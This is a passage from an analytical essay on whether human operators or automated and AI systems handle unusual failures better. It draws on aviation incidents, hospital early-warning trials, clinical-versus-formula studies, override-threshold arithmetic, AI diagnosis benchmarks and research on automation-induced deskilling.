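### Fourteen flights that could have ended worse

Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, looked for similar knowledge among airline pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the study, and the US transport department published it. They analysed 14 accidents and serious incidents between 1988 and 2018 that ended better than expected. They sorted the pilots' actions using Rasmussen's scheme, which separates practised skill (such as flying by hand), following known rules, and working out a new solution. They focused mainly on cases where pilots adapted a rule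 or had none to follow.

On Air France flight 066 in 2017, part of an engine broke away over Greenland. The flight computer's model did not include the extra drag from the wrecked engine, so the computer wrongly calculated that the aircraft could hold its speed at about 34,600 feet. The captain descended in steps, watching the speed at each height, and settled at 27,000 feet. He needed to know only that the computer's answer was wrong and that descending would help, not how much drag there was.

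Other crews relied on other people for information they lacked. When both air data computers failed on ExpressJet flight 4291 in 2015, the pilots asked air traffic controllers for the aircraft's ground speed and altitude. On United Airlines flight 1175 in 2018, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit went into the cabin to look at the damaged engine. In half of the 14 cases, the pilots needed help from additional pilots who happened to be on board, so the evidence is about having enough people as well as what each of them knew.

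The study also argues that machines can't replace pilots because they lack common sense and don't understand causes. This argument relies on articles from around 2021, which describe much weaker AI systems than those available now. The accident analyses are better evidence, since they record what particular crews knew and did.

### Qantas flight 32

One of the 14 flights shows operators using several kinds of knowledge together. On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people was climbing out of Singapore when the inner engine on its left wing broke apart. A badly made oil pipe had cracked and started a fire inside the engine. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring (Lacagnina, 2013, *Uncontained Failure*).

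The pilots heard two bangs, and then the aircraft's monitoring system began to display warnings, eventually more than a hundred. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two whose job was to check other pilots' work. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport while they worked out what was wrong. The captain flew while the others went through the procedures for more than 50 failures, which took about 50 minutes.

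The monitoring system could detect failed equipment, but it had no view of the wing. The second officer went into the cabin and saw the damage and the leaking fuel. This led the crew to discuss how each procedure would likely affect the fuel system before carrying it out. They decided to stop moving fuel between the wings because they could no longer trust the tanks and pipes.

The aircraft was about 50 tonnes over its maximum landing weight. When the pilots entered its condition into the landing software, it couldn't produce a landing distance. The calculation assumed a wet runway, but the crew knew it was dry. After they changed that setting, the software calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare.

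On the approach, the captain set equal thrust on the two outer engines and used the remaining inner engine to adjust the speed. The autopilot disconnected twice, the second time at about 800 feet, and the captain flew the rest by hand. The aircraft stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway, with very hot brakes and fuel still leaking from the wing. Firefighters covered the danger areas with foam. The pilots then had to choose between evacuating everyone at once on the emergency slides, which often causes injuries, and keeping them on board until stairs arrived. They judged that the foam had reduced the risk of fire enough to wait for the stairs, and nobody was hurt.

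The crew used an observation no sensor had recorded, an understanding of what a damaged fuel system might do, and a judgement about which risk to accept. But some of what they knew was simple fact that the automation could also have had. A camera could have shown the leak, and the runway's dry condition could have come from a weather report. The automation also helped throughout, by listing the failed systems, flying part of the approach and calculating the landing distance once it had the right information.

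Sarter and colleagues point out that the crew were fortunate to have three extra pilots, ample fuel and time to think. A crew of two might have coped as well, but we can't tell from this flight. The flight does show that people with additional information could make good use of the automation even when the aircraft no longer matched its designers' model.

### What a count of rescues leaves out

Sarter and colleagues found their cases mainly in a government database of lessons from accidents and among the winners of an airline pilots' award for airmanship. The prize-winning recoveries show what skilled crews can do, but not how often crews succeed, because the award leaves out those who failed.

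Even the successful cases include errors. Air Transat flight 236 is on the list because its pilots glided to an island runway in 2001 after both engines ran out of fuel, but earlier in the flight they had opened a valve that let fuel from the undamaged side flow to the leak. The researchers also compared five accidents in which aircraft lost power from both engines, with very different outcomes. One was TransAsia flight 235 in 2015, where one engine lost power soon after take-off and the captain shut down the working one.

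Holbrook and colleagues are concerned about the opposite bias, because investigators examine every airline accident in detail but hardly anyone records the flights on which a crew dealt with a fault and landed normally. They compare this to a story about the statistician Abraham Wald in the Second World War. Officers wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald advised them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident files likewise leave out the successes, so the common statistic that human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of accidents can't show whether pilots make flying safer or more dangerous.

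To correct this, the study cites an estimate that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. That figure also needs care, because many malfunctions are minor and the estimate doesn't include the problems that crews cause. Let *m* be the chance of a malfunction on a flight, *a* the chance that it leads to an accident if no crew deals with it, *b* the chance that it does so with a crew, and *e* the chance that a crew causes an accident on an otherwise normal flight. If malfunctions and crew errors are both rare causes of accidents, the crew prevents about

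*m*(*a* − *b*) − *e*

accidents per flight. Suppose *m* is 0.2, crews never mishandle a malfunction, and they cause one accident in every 10 million otherwise normal flights. If one malfunction in 100,000 would be disastrous without a crew, the crews prevent 20 accidents for each one they cause. If only one in 10 million would be disastrous, they cause five for each one they prevent. The 20 per cent figure is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what a capable automated system would have done with the same faults, and they would have to record routine errors as carefully as rescues.

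### Reading nurses' concern from their records

A randomised trial avoids much of this bias because it counts everyone's outcomes, including the failures. A recent one in hospitals tested one kind of operator knowledge. Experienced nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the usual measurements show it. They may not be able to explain why, but they start to measure the patient differently, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*. For example, they may check blood pressure sooner than required or add a comment to the chart.

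The CONCERN early warning system uses these habits as data. Its machine learning model takes in patterns in nurses' records, including how often and when they assess a patient, and produces an hourly risk score for the whole care team. Hospitals already had this information but made little use of it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that other staff rarely look at the notes in which nurses record their concerns.

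Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues tested CONCERN for a year and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial covered 74 clinical units in two American health systems, according to *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* in Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers randomised whole units, which makes sense because staff on the same ward share information and could hardly ignore a score for half of their patients. The units that used CONCERN had 33,024 hospital stays and the usual-care units had 27,869, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The ratios below compare the first group with the second, adjusted for differences between them.

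| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of death in hospital | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| Rate of sepsis | 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Rate of unexpected transfer to intensive care | 1.25 | 1.09 to 1.43 |
| Length of stay | 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.93 |

A ratio of 0.64 means that, at any point in their stay, patients whose teams used CONCERN died at a rate about 36 per cent lower than patients receiving usual care. The interval is consistent with a reduction of 22 to 47 per cent. The effect on sepsis was small, and its interval comes close to 1, the value for no difference. More patients had unplanned transfers to intensive care. Since fewer patients died, some of these transfers may have been early rescues, but each one took up a scarce bed, and the overall figures don't show how many were necessary.

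This trial is stronger evidence for premise 4 than any collection of accidents. Nurses had information about their patients that was worth passing on, and acting on it appears to have saved lives. But the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with an equally prominent score based only on vital signs, so some of the benefit may have come from giving teams an hourly reminder of any kind.

CONCERN also shows that a machine can capture part of what experienced people know, even when they can't put it into words. Its designers did not have to list the signs that worry a nurse, because the nurse's behaviour shows that something is wrong. The score doesn't show what is wrong, however, so a doctor who sees a high score may still have to ask the nurse. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti explains that the system would not work without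 nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

This dependence makes the system sensitive to how nurses work. If a hospital required nurses to check every patient every two hours, extra checks would be a less clear sign of concern. Nurses might also check a patient more often because the score was high, and those checks could raise the score further. Engineers would have to watch for this feedback, as with any model whose predictions change its own data. And if a hospital used the scores as a reason to employ fewer experienced nurses, it would lose the judgement that the scores depend on.

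### When nobody knows the whole system

One objection to premise 4 is that operators' models are incomplete too. Woods himself has made this point. His colleagues call it Woods's theorem: as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one agent's model of it falls rapidly. "Agent" here covers machines as well as people, including designers. The theorem is a generalisation from experience and has not been proved. If it is right, an operator's model of a large system may be no better than the automation's.

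The theorem appears at the start of SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report on a 2017 workshop about faults in web services. About 20 people from Etsy, IBM, IEX and Ohio State University attended. Each company presented a fault its engineers had dealt with. Every fault surprised the experts, usually because two parts of the system depended on each other in a way nobody had appreciated.

In one case, a group of servers took unusually long to start, and even simple commands on the main server took minutes to finish. That server and the network both seemed healthy. The engineers switched to a backup server, which worked well at first and then slowed down too. They found that a separate program, which collected the servers' activity records, had nearly stopped accepting them, so the records were piling up on the main server. The same problem slowed their investigation, because the company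 had installed a tool that recorded every command an engineer typed, and each command had to wait while the tool tried to save its record. Once the engineers shut down the record-collecting program, the servers started normally.

At the start, no engineer had a model of the system that explained this. According to the report, the experts succeeded because they used incomplete models as starting points, tested and dropped several explanations, and quickly revised what they believed. They also brought in colleagues who knew other parts of the system. One participant said the group was good at updating its model efficiently, rather than at having a good one to begin with.

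Engineers who each understand part of a system can understand much more of it together if their gaps differ. Suppose each of four engineers understands 60 per cent of the components, and their gaps are independent. The chance that none of them understands a given component is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, so together they cover about 97 per cent. If a fault involves two components, one engineer has only a 36 per cent chance of understanding both, while the group has a 95 per cent chance. But if all four learned the system from the same manual and have the same gaps, the group covers no more than one person does, just as extra aircraft sensors don't help if they all fail together.

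The engineers also have to combine what they know while time is short, so a company whose staff have all the necessary knowledge can still fail to bring it together before the damage spreads. SNAFUcatchers found that each new arrival could speed up the repair, but somebody had to stop working on the fault to explain what had happened so far. Managers who kept asking for progress reports made the work harder, and in one case the chat system the engineers relied on also failed, so they had to use the telephone.

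The reply to the objection is therefore that operators don't need complete models if they can revise the ones they have and ask others. The workshop shows only that this is possible, because the companies chose the cases themselves and had handled all of them successfully. Machines can increasingly do the same. An AI agent can now read the logs, code and chat records that those engineers searched by hand, and several agents can examine different parts of a system at once, although copies of the same model may share the same gaps. People have a clearer advantage when the missing fact was never recorded, such as when a fitter has changed a pump and told only the operator on shift.

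## Whether experienced people handle unusual cases better than machines

Even if the first four premises are all true, operators might still handle anomalies worse than the automation does. Suppose the chemical plant meets 100 anomalies that its software's model doesn't cover. The software shuts off the steam by default, which is right in 70 of them. Operators would have chosen correctly in 60. The plant would do better to let the software handle these anomalies, even though its model is incomplete and the operators know things it lacks. Showing that operators are "best placed" to handle anomalies therefore requires comparing how often they and the software succeed on the same cases.

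The check also has to include needless interventions. Operators aren't told which cases are real anomalies, so an operator who steps in whenever something looks odd will sometimes do so when the software was right.

### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have compared experts with machines for seventy years, beginning with simple statistical formulas. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Klein describe Meehl's review as the start of a sceptical tradition in research on experts. Kahneman belonged to that tradition, while Klein, who had interviewed the fire commanders, admired experts. They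 wrote the paper to find out where they disagreed.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. Formulas were clearly better in 63 studies, clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how much experience the clinicians had.

Much of the advantage that formulas have over experts comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted a formula that weighted the 11 test scales to match that clinician's judgements as closely as possible. On new cases, the formula nearly always did better than the clinician it was based on. It contained no knowledge the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

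Kahneman and Klein warn against reading these results as proof that experts are inept. The studies mostly concern outcomes that are hard for anyone to predict, where the useful signs are weak, and a formula detects weak signs more reliably than a person does. The studies have not shown clinicians missing a strong, obvious sign that the formula used.

The studies also report averages, which can hide what happens in unusual cases. Suppose that 1 case in 100 is unusual, that a formula is right in 80 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of unusual ones, and that a clinician is right in 70 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of unusual ones. The formula is right in 79 per cent of all cases and the clinician in 70 per cent, although the clinician is right three times as often in the unusual cases. Meehl's and Grove's reviews are therefore strong evidence against letting people make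 every decision, but much weaker evidence against letting them handle exceptions.

### Broken legs

Meehl recognised this himself. He imagined a formula that gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible person would still rely on the formula. Like the broken leg, the larger pump at the chemical plant is a decisive fact that the formula does not include.

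Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. People would improve on formulas if they overrode them only for facts as decisive as a broken leg, but they easily think of reasons why a case is special, and most of those reasons are weaker.

A more recent study of American courts, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), found the same tendency in most judges. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and 10 per cent did better. There were signs that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events. So some people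 can recognise unusual cases that an algorithm gets wrong, but a court or a plant that gives everyone the same freedom to override may get worse decisions overall.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose the plant's software decides at each start-up whether to open the steam valve wider or hold it back. In 1,000 start-ups, it chooses wrongly 20 times. The operator overrides it 25 times, and is right to do so in 10 of them. The operator has corrected half of the software's errors but has also reversed 15 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises from 20 to 25.

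Let *c* be the share of overrides that are correct, *B* the benefit of a correct override and *C* the cost of a mistaken one. The average gain from an override is

*cB* − (1 − *c*)*C*

which is positive only if

*c* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If every error is equally bad, *B* equals *C* and the operator has to be right more than half the time, but this operator is right 40 per cent of the time.

Errors are seldom equally bad, though. If holding back the steam needlessly costs £2,000 in delay, and failing to hold it back when necessary costs £50,000 in damage, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. The same 25 overrides then save the plant £470,000. If the operator instead switches off a safety system to save £2,000 in delay, and risks £50,000 in damage, the threshold is about 96 per cent. The operators at Three Mile Island made this second kind of override when they cut the flow of cooling water.

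The threshold can also be written in terms of how well the operator tells good decisions from bad ones. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *h* the chance that the operator overrides a wrong decision, and *g* the chance that the operator overrides a right one. Overriding helps if

*h*/*g* > (1 − *e*)*C* / (*eB*)

With equal costs and an error rate of 2 per cent, the operator must be 49 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. The operator in the example is about 33 times as likely. If engineers cut the error rate to half a per cent, the required ratio rises to 199. With the steam valve's actual costs and the original error rate, the required ratio is only about 2. *B* is smaller when there are more than two options, because the operator may replace one wrong answer with another.

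The clinical studies and the field's admiration for operators can both be right because they involve different thresholds. The studies mostly count errors equally, which sets a high threshold, but the threshold is often low for an operator who shuts a plant down as a precaution.

### Can anyone be an expert on the unprecedented?

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what is happening, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice and quick, clear feedback. They did not treat an expert's confidence as evidence that an intuition is sound, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one.

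Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. In one study, they could detect serious infections before blood tests did, and some of the signs they used were the opposite of those in adults. Forecasters of distant political events fail the first condition, and the experienced ones Philip Tetlock studied did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease and made his predictions come true.

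A true anomaly appears to meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, because nobody can have practised for an event that has never happened or had feedback on earlier attempts to handle it. Their example is a firefighter in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. An experienced firefighter may feel sure that the floor will hold, but that feeling comes from working in buildings with intact shielding.

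One reply is that noticing an anomaly and solving it are different skills. The signs of a normal start-up are regular, and an operator sees hundreds of start-ups, so a departure can stand out even if nobody has seen that particular one before. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising that a situation is new as a mark of real expertise.

The reply is that experienced people solve an anomaly by reasoning from what they know about the process, not by matching patterns. The operator at the chemical plant had never seen a start-up with the larger pump, but knew that more cold liquid takes longer to heat. That relationship still held, even though the case was new. The operator could also get feedback by holding the steam back for a few minutes and seeing whether the temperature caught up. Klein's fire commanders did something similar when they tested a plan in their heads.

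Operators who reason about causes can still start from a mistaken understanding of the situation, as they did at Three Mile Island. Their reasoning is most trustworthy when they can easily test an explanation before acting on it.

Experience has to mean more than years of service. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) argues that a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a system failure is not much of an expert compared with one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. She attributes the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after ice corrupted its airspeed readings, to the pilots' lack of the knowledge that comes from handling failures.

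Formulas in Meehl's tradition also handle anomalies badly. Kahneman and Klein list what such a formula needs, including an adequate set of variables, a supply of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. An unprecedented event meets none of these requirements. In 2009 that was a fair argument for leaving the event to a person, since the only alternative was a formula that was bound to get it wrong. Today's AI systems don't need a separate formula for each task, so people and machines need to be compared again.

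### Machines that ask questions

Lists of what people do better than machines go out of date. In a famous 1951 list, a committee planning American air traffic control rated machines poor at recognising patterns and coping with variation. In 2014 Cummings still gave the most uncertain tasks to people, partly because computer vision was weak and optimisation programs could consider only the variables their designers had chosen. Those were good reasons at the time, but they depended on the limits of the machines then available.

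Medical diagnosis now provides the best-documented challenge to the view that experienced people handle unusual cases better than machines. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for.

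Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model working alone settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, one of the system's questions was whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, and it reached the right answer for $795. That question came from knowledge of the ecology, in this case what a patient could get hold of on a ward.

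In that first version, 21 general physicians with a median of 12 years' experience were right in 20 per cent of cases, and the best was right in 41 per cent. They could not look anything up. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this rule took away the textbooks, colleagues and feedback that doctors normally rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

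The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 met part of this objection. MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of the hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent for those without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References helped the physicians considerably, but most of the gap remained. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47, which is evidence that its advantage is not limited to medical puzzles.

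The physicians worked alone, however, and hospitals normally refer the hardest cases of this kind to specialists or teams. The 304 published cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in a healthy person. The test also scored diagnoses without measuring whether patients survived, which matters in a hospital too.

For the ecology problem, the most important omission is in the simulated patient. When someone asked about something the case file did not mention, the second model made up a plausible answer consistent with the file. This was sensible, since replying "not available" would have hinted that the question was off track, and physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies found only eight that were potentially problematic. But the simulated patient is itself a model, and its surprises are limited to those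 the original doctors found and wrote down, so a fact like the unrecorded pump could never turn up.

### Real records, and real wards

A study in *Science* in April 2026 came closer to practice by using typically messy records from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. An early version of OpenAI's o1 model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). But the comparison used only written documents, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*, so a nurse or doctor had already seen the patient and decided what to write down. The physicians in the comparison also couldn't examine the patients themselves, as they normally would.

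Another study that month, by Arya Rao and colleagues, tested language models on successive stages of a medical case. The models were accurate at the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possibilities beforehand, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). M3 Global Research adds that they tended to settle on an answer too early when several explanations competed. This weakness matters for anomalies because someone facing an unfamiliar fault needs to keep several explanations open. The hand sanitiser case suggests that a better arrangement of the same model can partly correct it. People also settle too early, which is why Microsoft gave one of its simulated doctors the job of challenging the others.

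Hospitals can usually use a machine and a clinician together. A study published in July 2026 examined an automated warning score, the Epic Deterioration Index, in 11 New Jersey hospitals. Every 15 minutes the system recalculated each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and it called a rapid response team when the risk reached the highest category. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1 per cent before the system was introduced to 18.6 per cent afterwards, while the share of stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent. Transfers to intensive care did not increase.

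The odds of death fell by 24 per cent in the raw figures and by 18 per cent after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, so part of the raw fall came from a change in who the patients were. Unlike the CONCERN trial, the study compared two periods, and the hospitals had also trained their staff and changed how alerts reached them. The study's senior author credited "the partnership around the algorithm" for the result. The machine can keep checking patients without a break, and the team at the bedside decides what each alert means. The result is evidence that this division of labour works well, but it doesn't show whether the machine or the team would do better alone with a patient whose illness fitted no pattern.

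### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

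Adding the AI's help improved the result when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. This is what we would expect from the override threshold. A person who is generally weaker than the machine can still help by recognizing when it is wrong, but they must be very good at telling its errors from its correct answers, and few of the people in these experiments seem to have been.

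The average is limited evidence about anomalies for two reasons. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them are old. Most also used ordinary tasks, in which the person had little or no information that the machine lacked. An operator who knows about the pump has such information, unlike a volunteer looking at the same picture as the computer. The result is therefore a strong reason not to add a human check routinely, but weak evidence about the rare case where the person knows a relevant fact that the machine lacks.

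### Faults in live software

Software faults are a good test for AI agents because much of the evidence is already in a form they can read. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, argue that agents could surpass people here by searching more data at once, drawing on several specialities and avoiding some human biases. They acknowledge that people still usually decide what to do once a fault has been found in a complex system. Their paper reviews other work, and its case for agents rests on what agents ought to be able to do.

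In 2025 Junjielong Xu and colleagues published OpenRCA, a collection of 335 failures from three large business systems, with the logs and measurements recorded at the time. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5, identified the cause of 11 per cent of the failures. That model dates from 2024, and agents have become far more capable at software work since then, so the figure is a baseline from which we can infer little about what agents can do now.

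The test's set-up limits what the score shows, because the models had to work from recordings. Engineers dealing with a live fault can also experiment, for example by switching to a backup server. An agent with permission to run commands could do the same much faster, but it could also make the outage worse. A fair comparison would give engineers and agents the same new fault, the same access and the same penalty for breaking something, and would count failed repairs as well as successful ones.

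### Rare for one person, or new to everyone

Much of the disagreement comes from using "unusual" to mean both uncommon and unfamiliar. Consider a disease that strikes one person in 100,000 each year. A family doctor with 2,000 patients can expect to see one case every 50 years, so most such doctors would find it unfamiliar. But journals may contain hundreds of reports of it, and a language model has probably learned from many of them, so for the model the case is uncommon but not unfamiliar.

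Microsoft's hard cases are of this type, because the patients were new but each diagnosis already had a name in medicine. The system did about as well on the 56 most recent cases as on the older ones. Most of those 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so it was not simply remembering the answers. On this kind of problem, the evidence now favours the machine over a doctor working alone, by a wide margin. The argument that experience prepares people for rare events is weakest here, because no doctor sees as many rare cases in a career as the medical literature describes.

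Software faults often fall in between. The database, the network equipment and the operating system are well documented, but the way one company has connected them may not appear in any training data. A person or a machine then has to work out how familiar parts behave in a new combination, as the plant operator did with the pump.

The evidence on events that are new to everyone is mostly anecdotal. On 26 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor in Wuhan, saw an elderly couple whose lung scans did not look like ordinary pneumonia. She asked their son to have a scan although he felt well, and his lungs showed the same changes. She reported the cases the next day. The son's scan was decisive because it produced evidence that no existing record contained. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software searches the world's news for signs of outbreaks, alerted its customers on 31 December,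 after people had begun to write about the disease.

Zhang had worked through the SARS outbreak of 2003, so the disease was not entirely unfamiliar to her. People had also been falling ill since at least early December, and the story leaves out any doctor who treated one of them and noticed nothing odd. Researchers could run a better test by training a model only on text written before some surprise, then giving it and a group of experts the first confusing reports and letting both choose what to find out next. Until someone does that on a large scale, the claim that experienced people handle truly unprecedented cases best rests on a few well-told successes, as would the claim that machines do.

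## How automation weakens the operators who must correct it

Suppose the software at the chemical plant improves, and for five years it handles every start-up without help. Then a crew fits the wrong pump. The operator on shift has not controlled the steam by hand in those five years, and may never have. The fifth premise in the case for relying on operators is that they still have the skill, attention, time and means to act when an anomaly occurs. Good automation can undermine this premise even while it makes anomalies rarer.

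### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. When designers can't work out how to automate a task, they leave it to the operators. The operators' job can then become an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers may give little thought to helping operators do them.

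Operators then lose the skills those tasks need. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but after years of only watching, they may make it swing around the target as an inexperienced operator would. They then can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice.

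Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In a hypothetical plant where operators have to take over 40 times a year and four teams share the shifts, each team takes over about ten times a year. If better software cuts the total to two, each team takes over once every two years on average, and more than a third of teams will go two years without taking over.

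Monitoring the automation is also hard. The owners install software because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the software uses more readings than a person can, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

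Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on knowing they can take over. Her paper is a short review based mostly on other people's experiments. It includes no measurements of skill before and after automation, though later researchers have made some.

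### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). Hand control and instrument reading held up well, even among pilots who said they seldom practised them (Werfelman, *Use It or Lose It*, 2015). The pilots had more trouble with mental work that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that this is "flat-out intellectual work" in which pilots have to build a mental picture of the aircraft's position, rely on it and update it.

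This counts against the fifth premise, because operators facing an anomaly need that kind of thinking at least as much as manual skill. The pilots who had the most difficulty with it also tended to let their minds wander more while the automation was flying. The study can't show which caused which, but it suggests that what pilots do while the automation is working may matter, as well as how often they switch it off.

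*Flying the Needles* found more decline in hand skills. It measured how far 126 airline pilots strayed from the correct path while flying a precise landing approach by hand, using basic instruments. Pilots from long-haul fleets, who make fewer landings, strayed further than short-haul pilots. This kind of approach depends on making small, well-timed corrections, a skill Bainbridge had expected to fade especially quickly.

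Recent practice predicted the pilots' accuracy better than total flying experience did. Pilots may not realise they are out of practice. In a 2008 simulator comparison by Michael Gillen, airline pilots rated their manual flying higher than their performance justified. These studies compared different pilots at one point in time, so age and other differences between the groups may explain part of the results.

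### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

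*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off automatically according to the date. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 per cent in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

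A Norwegian trial reached a different result in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so the percentages below can be compared within each row but not between the two countries.

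| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle column gives a reason for caution about the Polish result. If the software helped, the rate for examinations with it should have been higher than the old rate of 28.4 per cent, but it was only 25.3. Something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate in both groups. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

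The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a large change.

If AI did cause the decline, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. They use this argument to discount other effects of time, but it also counts against forgetting. They suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software may be less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was marking polyps.

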